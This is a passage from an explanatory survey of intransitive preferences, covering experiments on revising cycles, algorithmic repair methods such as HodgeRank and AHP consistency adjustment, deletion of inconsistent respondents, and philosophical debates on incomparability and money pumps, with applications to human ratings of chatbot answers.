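Part of the difference between the studies comes from which people they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had chosen a rule and then broken it, which excludes those most likely to reject the rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their analysis to people who had wanted the assistant from the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43%. The last two rows of this table apply the same definition to Nielsen and Rehbeck's violations, leaving out unresolved conflicts and other changes.

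| Transitivity violations | Intentional share of interpretable cases |
|---|---|
| Herweg and colleagues, matched outcomes | 73% |
| Herweg and colleagues, original format | 83% |
| Herweg and colleagues, matched outcomes, only people who first wanted the assistant | 43% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, all violations | 7% (2 of 29) |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, three-lottery cycles only | 29% (2 of 7) |

The last row suggests that the difference between the experiments may come from the tasks more than from wording or pressure. All the transitivity tests in Bonn used three lotteries, while most of the violations in Ohio came from the price list, where nobody dropped the rule. Without the price list, the two experiments' results look closer, but seven cases are too few to say by how much.

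In a 2024 version of the paper, Herweg and colleagues compared their results more directly with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They took the participants who had seen the original format, kept only violations by people who had wanted the assistant, and sorted them as Nielsen and Rehbeck had. Of 42 violations of transitivity, people left 64% unchanged, dropped the assistant in 31%, and revised their choices to be transitive in none. The zero is surprising because in the 2026 version about one in six of the interpretable violations in this format are mistakes, and all of these would have to come from people who only asked for the assistant at the end. But even if the zero is slightly too low, revisions were far rarer than in Ohio.

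The remaining design changes could all have contributed. People may have been less convinced that they ought to follow the sensible rules when there were no absurd ones for comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck told their participants that their choices were inconsistent with a rule, while Herweg and colleagues only reminded theirs what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen. A participant who saw two cycles together might have taken them as evidence about what she wanted, rather than as two separate slips. Only the display format varied within the Bonn experiment, so the effects of the other changes cannot be separated.

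The Bonn procedure also made it easy to do nothing, because participants went through several information screens for each axiom and had to click a button before they could change anything. Participants who had turned down the assistant, made a cycle and then changed nothing counted as having violated transitivity intentionally. If they had accepted the assistant and changed nothing, their choices would have been hard to interpret. Inaction could therefore add to the count of intentional violations but not to the count of mistakes.

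Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their results. They point out that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations but only 3% of the mistakes, which shows that some participants actively rejected an axiom they had first accepted. In the other 71% of intentional violations, people had turned down the assistant from the start and never changed their minds.

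People may turn down an assistant without rejecting transitivity, because they like to make their own choices or expect those choices to be transitive anyway. Nielsen and Rehbeck make this point about people in their experiment who did not choose a rule. "Intentional" is therefore too strong a word for some of the cycles in Bonn, as is "mistake" for some of the revisions in Ohio.

### Showing the conflict without offering a rule

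An experimenter can also show people a conflict without asking them to approve a general rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did this in a survey on retirement savings with 596 students. The students first made the same investment decisions presented in different ways, for example with a risk shown as a single lottery or as a series of steps. The researchers then put the conflicting answers side by side, explained the conflict and let the students reconsider, over more than one round. On average, the students' revisions made their answers more consistent.

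This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's view that people want to remove at least some inconsistencies, because nobody had asked the students to endorse an axiom beforehand. It is weaker evidence about cycles. Two presentations of the same investment have the same consequences, so a student who answers them differently has probably misread one, whereas no two answers in a cycle contradict each other directly.

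Explanations do not always persuade people. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed 29 participants arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, an axiom closely related to independence. Few participants revised their choices to follow it. In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with more people and real payments, and violations again persisted. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the 1974 result as a sign that the wish to please an experimenter may not be very strong. The result could equally mean that people revise less when they also hear a good argument for their original choice.

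When a company returns a cycle to a rater and explains only why cycles are a problem, it will probably get more revisions than if it also explains that she may have had good reasons for all three choices. The number of revisions therefore depends partly on the explanation, which makes it a poor measure of how many cycles were errors.

### From a revision to a considered view

A revision is good evidence of a rater's considered view if she understood the conflict, could have kept her answers just as easily, and had a reason for changing the particular answer she changed. The price list comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the correct repair usually means changing one or two answers. In an isolated cycle, such as the one about the wine stain, any of the three choices could be the wrong one. A rater who changes C over A to A over C has therefore shown that she is willing to give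 up the cycle, but not that she likes A best.

None of the experiments on transitivity let people say they had no preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they cannot identify indifference. A participant whose cycle came from a near-tie could only revise her choices, drop the rule, or appear to stand by them. A rater who is torn has the same problem.

Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues asked people to repeat their revised choices later without seeing their earlier answers. This would be a useful test. Suppose a rater revises a cycle to the order A, B, C and compares each pair again a week later. If that is her real order and she errs in one comparison out of ten, she will give the same order 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% if she has no preference and chooses at random.

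## Repair by algorithm, and whether repaired data are better

Sending comparisons back to raters takes their time, and an analyst with an old data set may be unable to reach them. Algorithmic repair avoids both problems because a program changes the judgments without consulting the raters. The repaired judgments are more consistent, but they may not describe the raters' preferences more accurately. The few experiments on this question are mostly small.

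### Reversing the fewest comparisons

Slater's measure of inconsistency also provides a method of repair. A program finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the rater's choices, then reverses the contradicted choices. *On the Minimum Violations Ranking of a Tournament* applies the same criterion to players, counting a violation whenever the ranking puts a player above someone who beat him.

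The rule makes statistical sense if the rater has a true ranking and errs on every comparison with the same probability $e$. A ranking that contradicts $k$ of her $N$ choices would lead to exactly those choices with probability

$$e^k(1-e)^{N-k}$$

For any error rate below one half, this is highest when $k$ is lowest, so the ranking that needs the fewest reversals is also the most likely one.

Five options have 120 possible rankings, and a program can try them all. Ten options have about 3.6 million, and no known method is fast for every large set of options. Mikhailov and Siraj use a shortcut for AHP matrices. They draw the judgments as arrows between options and reverse the arrows most responsible for three-way cycles. Their results are similar to those of an optimization method.

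No search method can settle an isolated triad of equally strong preferences. Reversing any one of the three choices repairs the cycle equally well but produces a different winner, so the program has to choose arbitrarily. If it always reversed the last comparison in the list, and thousands of raters saw the pairs in the same order, the same answer would win every time this cycle occurred. Choosing at random would at least avoid that bias. If the rater has stated how strong her preferences are, the program can reverse the weakest, but she may be quite certain of a slight preference.

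Even when the rater has a true ranking, repairing an isolated triad usually fails to recover it. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand and she errs 10% of the time, then after a cycle each of the three rankings that can be reached by reversing one choice has a probability of 30%, and the other three share the remaining 10%. The repaired ranking is therefore wrong 70% of the time, and its top answer is her real favourite a third of the time, no better than a guess. Each of her original choices has a 63% chance of being right, so reversing one lowers the expected number of correct choices from 1.90 to 1.63.

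Repair is much more likely to be correct when the other comparisons suggest which choice is wrong. In the earlier example with four chatbot answers, the choice of D over A belongs to two circular triads, and every other choice belongs to at most one. Under the same assumptions, that choice is wrong 78% of the time, and the repaired ranking A, B, C, D is right 56% of the time.

A program could therefore repair cycles like this one and report the isolated triads without changing them. *Tournaments, transitivity and pairwise comparison matrices* similarly points out that no inherent rule forbids intransitivities in a set of comparisons, but that analysts should make them explicit and change them where appropriate. An analyst can also use Slater's rule without believing that every reversed choice was a mistake. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, applies the rule to individual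 preferences while arguing that intransitive ones may rest on reasonable considerations.

### Fitting scores and dropping the remainder

The other common repair changes the strengths of the judgments instead of reversing a few of them. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a version called HodgeRank, which works with margins, such as "A is better than B by 2". It also works for Saaty's AHP matrices, because taking logarithms turns their ratios into margins.

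Let $y_{ij}$ be the average margin by which raters prefer option $i$ to option $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the number of raters who compared the two. HodgeRank looks for the scores $s_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-y_{ij})^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for large sets. If raters compared every pair equally often, an option's score is its average margin over all the options, including a margin of zero over itself.

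Suppose a rater says that A is better than B by 2, B is better than C by 1, and A and C are tied. The average margins give A a score of 2/3, and B and C a score of −1/3 each.

| Judgment | Stated margin | Margin between the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The scores put A one point above both B and C, which are tied. Consistent margins would add up to zero around the loop, but the stated margins add up to 3. The method spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three judgments.

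The fit changes all three judgments, although a single slip could explain the conflict. If the rater meant to put A above C by 3, her order is A, B, C. If she meant to put B above A by 1, B comes first and A and C tie for second. If she meant to put C above B by 2, A and C tie for first. The fitted order, with A first and B and C tied for second, matches none of these.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a variant that minimizes the sum of the absolute deviations instead of their squares, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. It doesn't help in this example because all three single-slip explanations reach the smallest possible sum, 3, as do the least-squares scores.

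With more options, the absolute-deviation fit can be much better than least squares. Suppose the rater also compares the three options with D, and her true scores are 4 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. She states every margin correctly except that she says A and C are equal. The absolute-deviation fit recovers the true scores. Least squares puts A above C by 1.5, which corrects half of the error, but it also moves four of her five correct margins by 0.75 each. Squaring penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones, so least squares spreads the error over correct judgments.

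Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because a large remainder means that no set of scores describes the data well. In the example with three options, the squared margins add up to 5 and the squared remainders to 3, so 60% of the total is cyclic. They also divide the remainder into a local part, which comes from triads, and a global part, which comes from longer loops whose triads are consistent or incomplete. If most of the remainder is local, the ranking may be reliable for options that are far apart but not for close neighbours. In their example, gourmets disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first.

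Judgments can have a remainder without forming a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that judgments become intransitive when the cyclic component dominates the component that scores can represent. The disproportionate AHP judgments discussed earlier, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C by the same amount, have a remainder but still give an obvious ranking.

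Jiang and colleagues stress that cyclic inconsistencies are not necessarily due to error. The method measures how much of the data a ranking leaves out, but not whether that part is error. An analyst who keeps only the scores is in effect treating it as error.

Developers make the same decision when they train an ordinary reward model. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are, to a first approximation, what remains of the raters' judgments after the cyclic part is removed. Researchers have begun to build models that keep both parts. The hybrid model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a cyclic term to a Bradley-Terry score, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates the two parts with the same mathematics as HodgeRank.

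### What would count as better data

Repair lowers the measured inconsistency by design, so a lower consistency ratio is no evidence that the data improved. Better evidence would be that the repaired judgments predict the rater's later choices more accurately than the originals do, agree more closely with an independent measure such as a true distance, or come closer to the answers she gives when asked the same questions a few weeks later. An experimenter can also show her the original and repaired rankings without saying which is which, and ask which represents her better.

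Several of the studies below compare consistent people with inconsistent people, rather than repaired data with the original data. Consistent people may have been more careful. If so, their answers will do better on most of these tests, but repairing a careless person's answers will not make up for the lack of care.

### Simulations that favour repair

The clearest support for repair comes from a simulation in *The analytic hierarchy process* (Finan and Hurley, 1997). The simulated decision-maker is unsure of her preferences and draws each judgment at random from a distribution centred on her true one. When the CR was already below 0.10, lowering it further by a given amount, with the smallest possible changes to the judgments, made the analysis more reliable on average. The result does not cover matrices that fail the 0.10 limit, which are the ones analysts usually want to repair.

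A simulation needs a truth to compare the repaired judgments with. If that truth fits a single set of scores, as it usually does in simulations of pairwise comparisons, repair has an advantage from the start. The entire cyclic remainder then comes from error, and removing it can only bring the judgments closer to the truth. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ judgments, but $n-1$ score differences determine them all. If the errors are independent and equally large, dropping the least-squares remainder therefore removes this share of the squared error on average:

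$$1-\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=1-\frac{2}{n}$$

That is a third of the error with three options and 60% with five. This follows from the assumptions alone, so such a simulation adds no evidence about people.

The repair brings individual judgments closer to the truth but does not improve the ranking, because fitting scores to the repaired judgments gives exactly the same scores as fitting them to the original ones. This limitation may not apply to Finan and Hurley's result, because they adjusted the matrices in a different way that can change the weights.

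If the rater's true preferences contain a cycle, repair can make the judgments worse. Suppose that, on top of any differences in score, she really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by a margin of $c$ each, and that her errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected squared error of her three judgments is $3\sigma^2$ before repair and $2\sigma^2+3c^2$ after it. Repair therefore helps only if $c$ is less than about $0.58\sigma$. If $c$ is 1, $\sigma$ must be more than about 1.7. A simulation that assumes consistent true preferences sets $c$ to zero, so it cannot show whether people's cycles are errors.

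### Prediction and agreement with other measures

Mulye (1996), in *Inconsistency ratio and prediction*, tested whether more consistent people are easier to predict. He paid 120 business students five dollars each to evaluate running shoes that differed in colour, brand, style and price. The students made 24 pairwise comparisons, in which they compared the four attributes with each other and the variants within each attribute, such as different colours. Mulye used the resulting weights to predict how each student would rate or rank five complete shoes at the end of the interview.

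The predictions were slightly less accurate for less consistent students. Accuracy correlated at −0.27 with the average inconsistency ratio for the variants and at −0.21 with the ratio for the attributes. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the larger accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy between students. When Mulye entered all five ratios in a regression, only the one for colour had a significant effect.

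The true relationship could be stronger, because five shoes give only a rough measure of how predictable a student is. Students with a high ratio could also go back and change some comparisons, and Mulye kept no record of who did. Anyone who changed answers just to lower the ratio would have done so without improving the weights. But even a stronger correlation would not show that repairing the inconsistent students' answers would have made those students more predictable. Mulye questioned whether the extra comparisons were worth the effort, since 13 of the 24 would have been enough to calculate the weights.

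Cheng and Li (2003), in *Utility of consistency measure in the analytic hierarchy process*, compared AHP judgments about construction supply chains with simple ratings. Respondents with acceptable consistency gave judgments that agreed with the ratings, and Cheng and Li concluded that consistent answers are reliable. In Sato and Tan's surveys of Japanese students, however, the average CR was about the same whether or not a student's comparisons agreed with her direct ranking. Both studies checked answers against other answers from the same kind of respondent, so neither could detect a mistaken view that respondents expressed consistently.

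Distances are a better standard because they have true values. In Antoniades and Ishizaka's distance task, each participant had three sets of weights: the original ones, those after her own revisions, and those a program had corrected by goal programming, an optimization technique. Antoniades and Ishizaka report that the original weights were closest to the true values for 20 of the 31 participants, the revised ones for 9 and the program-corrected ones for 2.

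This count may overstate how well the original weights performed. Thirteen participants made no revisions in this task, so their original and revised weights were identical, and the ties may have counted as wins for the original.

The size of the errors is more informative. Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, extended the experiment to 62 participants and give these average weights:

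| City | True value | Original | After own revisions | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 0.471 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.338 |
| London | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.267 |
| Cardiff | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Liverpool | 0.078 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| Edinburgh | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

The average error per city was 0.047 for the original weights, 0.045 after the participants' own revisions and 0.070 after automatic repair. The participants' revisions barely reduced the error, while automatic repair increased it by about half, mostly by making the cities look more alike than they are. All three sets of average weights still put the cities in the right order, so automatic repair would not have affected an analyst who needed only the order.

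This is the most direct evidence against automatic repair, since it compares the same people's judgments before and after repair. But it covers only one task and one algorithm, and a method that changed fewer judgments might have done less damage.

### Which ranking people choose

Most preferences have no true value to check against, so researchers have to ask people which ranking suits them. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) had graduate students compare cars, used an algorithm to remove the intransitive judgments and generate a new ranking, and asked the students whether it represented their preferences better. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, reports that most of the 18 students said it did not. Linares concluded that removing intransitivities may not be worth the effort.

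Students who said the new ranking was no better may have found the two equally good, so this result does not show that automatic correction makes the ranking worse, although later authors sometimes describe it that way. The sample is also very small. If all 18 students had answered by tossing a coin, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least ten of them rejected the new ranking.

The Portsmouth experiment was a replication that added a third option, the participant's own revision. The table shows how many participants preferred each ranking in the blind choice at the end. The larger sample includes the 31 people from 2014.

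| Task and sample | Original | After own revisions | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of travelling, 2014 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Distances, 2014 | 5 | 13 | none listed |
| Ways of travelling, extended sample | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Distances, extended sample | 12 | 18 | 4 |

For the ways of travelling, people's choices were split about as evenly as possible among the three rankings. One reason may be that the rankings were hard to tell apart. The train's average weight, for instance, was 0.187 originally, 0.190 after revision and 0.183 after automatic repair. For the distances, only four of 34 people chose the automatic ranking. More people chose their revised ranking than their original one, but the difference could be due to chance.

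The counts leave out some of the people most likely to favour their original answers. In the 2014 paper, Antoniades and Ishizaka excluded participants who had declined to revise anything, although they note that declining implies a preference for the original ranking. Participants were also imperfectly blinded to where the rankings came from, since someone who had just moved London above Cardiff could easily recognize the ranking in which London had moved up.

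Hiding a ranking's origin still matters, because people tend to move towards a ranking produced by a formal method. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which participants first ranked the options directly and then worked through a formal decision method. In a final ranking, 80% changed their original order, mostly towards the method's result. They may have learned something from the exercise or trusted the calculation more than their own judgment. Asking people whether they approve of a repaired ranking does not distinguish between these explanations.

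### An algorithm compared with asking again

Raharjo, Halim and Wanto (2001), in *Evaluating comparison between consistency improving method and resurvey in AHP*, tested an algorithm against respondents' second answers. Seven people filled in comparisons for choosing an employee, a car and a journal, producing 123 matrices. The CR was too high in 32 of them.

The algorithm moves every judgment part of the way towards the ratio of the current weights. If $a_{ij}$ is the judgment and $w_i/w_j$ the ratio of the weights, the new value is

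$$a_{ij}^{\lambda}\left(\frac{w_i}{w_j}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the CR is below 0.10. Raharjo and colleagues accepted the result only if no entry in the matrix had changed by 2 or more and a measure of the average change was below 1. By this standard the algorithm could repair 15 of the 32 matrices, or 46.88%. For 66.67% of those 15, which is ten matrices, the resulting ranking matched the one from the resurvey. The algorithm therefore produced an acceptable repair that agreed with the respondent's new answers in fewer than a third of the cases.

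The two rankings counted as a match if their correlation was statistically significant. With five options, this test allows only one pair to be reversed, so it is fairly strict about order, but it ignores the size of the weights. In the example that Raharjo and colleagues print, option C has a weight of 0.29 after the resurvey and 0.09 after the automatic repair, yet the two results count as a match.

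They also observe that the algorithm gives nearly the same weights as the inconsistent matrix and so cannot correct wrong ones. With three options, the weights do not change at all. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A by a factor of 3 each, all the weights are equal, so the algorithm moves every judgment towards 1. If it takes small steps, it stops when the factors have fallen to about 1.4, because the CR is then just under 0.10. The result also meets both limits on how much the entries may change, so the matrix passes every check in the procedure even though the cycle remains.

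Raharjo and colleagues conclude that asking again is the best solution. In their data, resurveying and the algorithm often gave different answers, which is a good reason not to treat the algorithm as a substitute for the respondent. But they took the second answers as the truth without testing them, and people may change an answer because they were asked twice. A third round some weeks later would have shown whether the resurvey or the algorithm came closer to respondents' later answers. None of the repair experiments described here included such a delayed retest.

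### Deleting inconsistent respondents

Researchers sometimes remove a person's judgments instead of changing them. Health economists have done this in discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as treatments with different waiting times and risks. They have excluded respondents who fail a test of non-satiation, for instance by choosing an option that offers less of something good and is no better in any other way. They have also excluded people with lexicographic preferences, who make every choice by the attribute that matters most to them.

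Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue against this practice. They claim that researchers label too many answers as irrational, not that all the deleted answers were rational. Someone who appears to fail a test may have a reason that the researcher did not think of. For example, a patient who turns down the cheaper of two otherwise identical treatments may suspect that it is worse in some way the questionnaire omits, in which case deleting her answers removes a valid preference.

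Deletion can also bias the sample. If the people who fail the test differ from the others, perhaps in age or education, the remaining respondents no longer represent the population. Deletion also makes the estimates less precise. Losing 30% of the respondents makes the standard errors about 20% larger.

With pairwise comparisons, the deletion rule can be harsher than the researcher intended. Suppose each rater judges ten separate triads and the researcher removes everyone with at least one cycle. This would remove 94% of raters who choose by tossing a coin, but also 61% of raters who have a true ranking and err in one comparison in ten, and 39% of those who err in only one in twenty. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading them would pass, because ordering answers by length never produces a cycle. The remaining data could therefore contain a larger share of mechanical answers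 than before.

A lexicographic respondent who always chooses the treatment with the lowest risk is perfectly transitive, and may care about risk far more than anything else. A researcher who deletes such respondents along with those who make cycles removes both the most and the least consistent people in the sample.

Researchers have other ways to deal with doubtful answers. *Rationalising the 'irrational'* had respondents think aloud during a choice experiment, so that the researchers could compare their reasoning with the results of the rationality tests. Lancsar and Louviere suggest that random utility theory may accommodate many of the answers that researchers now delete. In that theory, a choice depends on how much a person values each option plus a random element, so an occasional odd answer needs no special treatment. Bradley-Terry is a model of this kind. An analyst with enough answers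 from each rater can extend it by giving each rater a separate error rate, so that erratic raters influence the scores less without being excluded.

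## When a cycle expresses ambivalence

Giving erratic raters less influence makes sense if their cycles are errors. But careful people make cycles too, sometimes because they have a good reason for each choice and the reasons conflict.

### Conflicting criteria

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and without the option of a tie. The three partners ranked differently on three qualities:

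| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The pattern matches the earlier table of accuracy, clarity and brevity, so a student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Seventeen students (27%) showed this cycle, which May attributed to this rule.

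The rule leads to a cycle because it counts wins and ignores margins. A student who added up ratings of each partner's qualities could not have made a cycle, because numerical totals can always be put in order. But she would have had to decide how much beauty makes up for a given lack of intelligence, and someone torn between the two may not be able to.

Slips are unlikely to explain so many cycles in one direction. If each student had a fixed order and erred with probability $e$ on each pair, the chance of this particular cycle would be at most $e(1-e)^2$, which peaks at about 15%.

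Another explanation fits nearly as well as May's, however. Suppose each student picked one quality at random for each pair and ignored the other two. Each student would make May's cycle with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle about 4% of the time. We would then expect about 18 students to make May's cycle and two to make the reverse. In the experiment, 17 made May's cycle and none made the reverse. Repeating the questions could have distinguished the two explanations, but May's students answered each question only once. Regenwetter and colleagues list the experiment among those that count cycles across people, and they object that we can learn little from such counts about how close a group is to being transitive.

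### Regret

A person can also make a cycle because she wants to avoid regret. Herweg and colleagues used these three lotteries, here called K, L and M, in which a single random draw determines what all three pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| L | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| M | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who picks lottery K and gets €5 may learn that lottery L would have paid €14. Suppose that in each pair she works out the largest factor by which each lottery's payoff could fall short of the other's, and picks the lottery with the smaller factor.

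| Pair | Worst case if she picks the first | Worst case if she picks the second | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| K or L | €5 instead of €14 (factor 2.8) | €14 instead of €24 (1.7) | L |
| L or M | €3 instead of €9 (3.0) | €9 instead of €14 (1.6) | M |
| M or K | €9 instead of €24 (2.7) | €5 instead of €9 (1.8) | K |

She prefers L to K, M to L and K to M. This simple rule ignores the probabilities, but she makes the same three choices if she squares the logarithm of each factor, so that large misses count disproportionately, and weights the results by their probabilities. Whether there is a cycle does depend on how she measures regret, however. If she applies the simple rule to differences in euros instead, she prefers K to both L and M, so there is no cycle.

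In a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 21% of 100 people made this cycle with half the amounts, in pounds. Herweg and colleagues' results suggest that regret is not the main cause of such cycles. In their experiment, 28% of participants made at least one cycle when the screen showed which payments went together, but 45% did when it listed each lottery's payments separately, so that they could not see what they might miss.

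With both regret and counting wins, how good an option seems depends on what it is compared with. Similarly, a rater may not notice that a chatbot's answer about medicines lacks a warning until she sees it beside an answer that includes one.

### Equal, incomparable or undecided

Other cycles come from people who follow no rule because they cannot rank the options. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job. Answer A sets out the financial risks, and answer B helps the person work out what they want from their career. A rater may find neither answer better for one of three reasons. She may be indifferent, meaning she finds them equally good. She may be undecided, meaning she could rank them with more time or information. Or the answers may be incomparable, meaning neither is better but they are not equally good.

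The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for equality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang later developed it under the name of the small-improvement argument. Let A+ be answer A with one confusing sentence fixed. The argument goes like this:

1. The rater judges that neither A nor B is better.
2. She judges that A+ is better than A.
3. She still does not judge that A+ is better than B.
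4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. A and B are therefore not equally good.

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang argues that people can compare them, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". A single score per answer cannot represent either relation, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

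One objection is that the rater may simply be undecided. Perhaps B is better than both versions of A and she has not realized it yet. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) cites a related distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a gap in someone's preferences "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Giving the rater more time or information may close a tentative gap but should not close an assertive one.

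The rater may also be unable to notice small differences. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, B 10.6 and A+ 11.2, and she notices only differences greater than 1. She can tell that A+ is better than A, but B seems equal to both. Her answers pass the small-improvement test for incomparability, even though she values all three options on a single scale.

Improving A a second time can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a rater notices only differences greater than 1. If B seems equal to A only because the difference is too small to notice, B is worth at most 1 more than A. Two noticeable improvements raise A's value by more than 2, so the improved A must be noticeably better than B. If the rater still cannot choose between them, the gap in her preferences is wider than this kind of imprecision can explain.

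Incomparability appears to be fairly common in experiments. Gerasimou (2021) analysed choice data that made it possible to tell indifference from indecisiveness. Models with incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants.

### How a forced choice creates a cycle

A rater who finds A and B incomparable still has to pick one if the form requires a choice. Suppose she prefers A+ to A but picks at random when she compares either of them with B. A quarter of the time, she will choose A over B and B over A+, which completes a cycle. Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives."

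*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an ambivalent person with two relations. The first contains the comparisons she finds easy. It is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second contains the choices she makes when she has to choose, so it covers every pair but may form cycles. The model requires easy comparisons to carry over to hard ones. If she easily prefers A+ to A, and she chooses A over B, she should also choose A+ over B.

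The cycle of A+, A and B breaks this requirement, so she has made at least one choice that she has reason to correct. A cycle of three hard comparisons doesn't necessarily break it. A conflict of reasons is therefore a more plausible explanation when the rater found all three comparisons difficult.

### Whether a rational person can keep a cycle

Philosophers and economists often defend transitivity with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with cyclic preferences worse off. Suppose she owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

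1. She prefers C to A, so she pays €1 to swap A for C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays €1 to swap C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays €1 to swap B for A.

She owns A again and has lost €3. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can start over.

The obvious reply is that she can see what is coming and refuse the last trade, or the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson answers with a pump that takes the money at the start. The person knows in advance that she will face up to three choices:

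1. She can take A and pay €1, or continue.
2. She can take B for free, or continue.
3. She can take either C or A for free.

She reasons backwards from the third choice, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second choice is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. The first choice is then between B and A minus €1. If she prefers A to B by more than €1, she pays, although she could have had A for free by continuing to the end. She pays because she foresees her later choices, so foresight does not protect her here.

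She could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to continue to the end and take A. Gustafsson's defence assumes that a rational choice depends only on what is still ahead. On that assumption, she would take C at the third choice whatever she had planned. Philosophers who think it can be rational to stick to a plan reject this assumption.

Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that a rater does not have them. A record of her judgments can be accurate even if the judgments are unwise. The pump also does not work against a rater whose cycle came from forced choices between incomparable options, because she has no preference for C over A that would make her pay to swap A for C.

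A person who finds some options incomparable may still lose through a different series of trades. Suppose she prefers A+ to A but finds B incomparable with both. She may trade A+ for B and later B for A, ending up with A when she could have kept A+. Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. But nothing requires the trader to accept both trades, and she can refuse the second because she remembers giving up A+.

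### Whether "better than" is transitive

Larry Temkin goes further in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), arguing that "better than", all things considered, may itself be intransitive. One of his cases starts with a period of torture. Each later option involves pain that is slightly milder but lasts much longer, and the last is a very long life with an extra mosquito bite every month. At each step most people think the shorter, slightly worse pain is the better option. If "better than" is transitive, the torture is better than the mosquito bites, which hardly anyone believes.

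Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. The difference in duration can decide which of two pains is worse when they are similar in intensity, but it matters much less when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite. The gamble cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found had a similar pattern, with small trade-offs in one direction and a large one in the other.

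John Broome has defended the main reply, that transitivity is part of the meaning of a comparative. If one tower is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third. On this view, at least one judgment in Temkin's series is false. A likely candidate is a comparison between two enormously long periods, since people have little feeling for the difference between a thousand years and ten thousand. Temkin replies that "better" may not work like "taller", because how good an option is may depend on what it is compared with.

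An analyst can examine a rater's cycle without settling this dispute. If Temkin is right, all of the rater's choices may be correct. If Broome is right, one of them is wrong, but a program has no good basis for picking which, because thoughtful people have disagreed for decades about which step in such a series to give up.

### Forms that let a rater express ambivalence

A tie button lets a rater avoid inventing a preference, but it does not distinguish equal options from incomparable ones. Suppose a rater prefers A+ to A but finds B incomparable with both, so she clicks "tie" for each pair that includes B. Her answers now form a cycle under the definition that allows ties. A consistency check would flag these answers even though each was the most honest one available.

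A separate "cannot compare" button avoids this problem because the analyst can leave those pairs out of the ranking instead of treating them as equal. However, a rater in a hurry may use the button to skip difficult comparisons. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a more detailed design, in which people say whether they are sure that they prefer a lottery, sure that they prefer a certain amount of money, or unsure. Those who are unsure about several amounts then give their best estimate of where they would switch. A similar form for chatbot answers could record both a rater's doubt and which answer she leans toward.

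Strength-of-preference ratings are less suitable for recording ambivalence. A rater may choose "slightly better" because two answers barely differ, or because one is much more accurate and the other much kinder. In the second case, an analyst who reverses the weakest judgment in a cycle would treat a serious conflict as a trivial difference.

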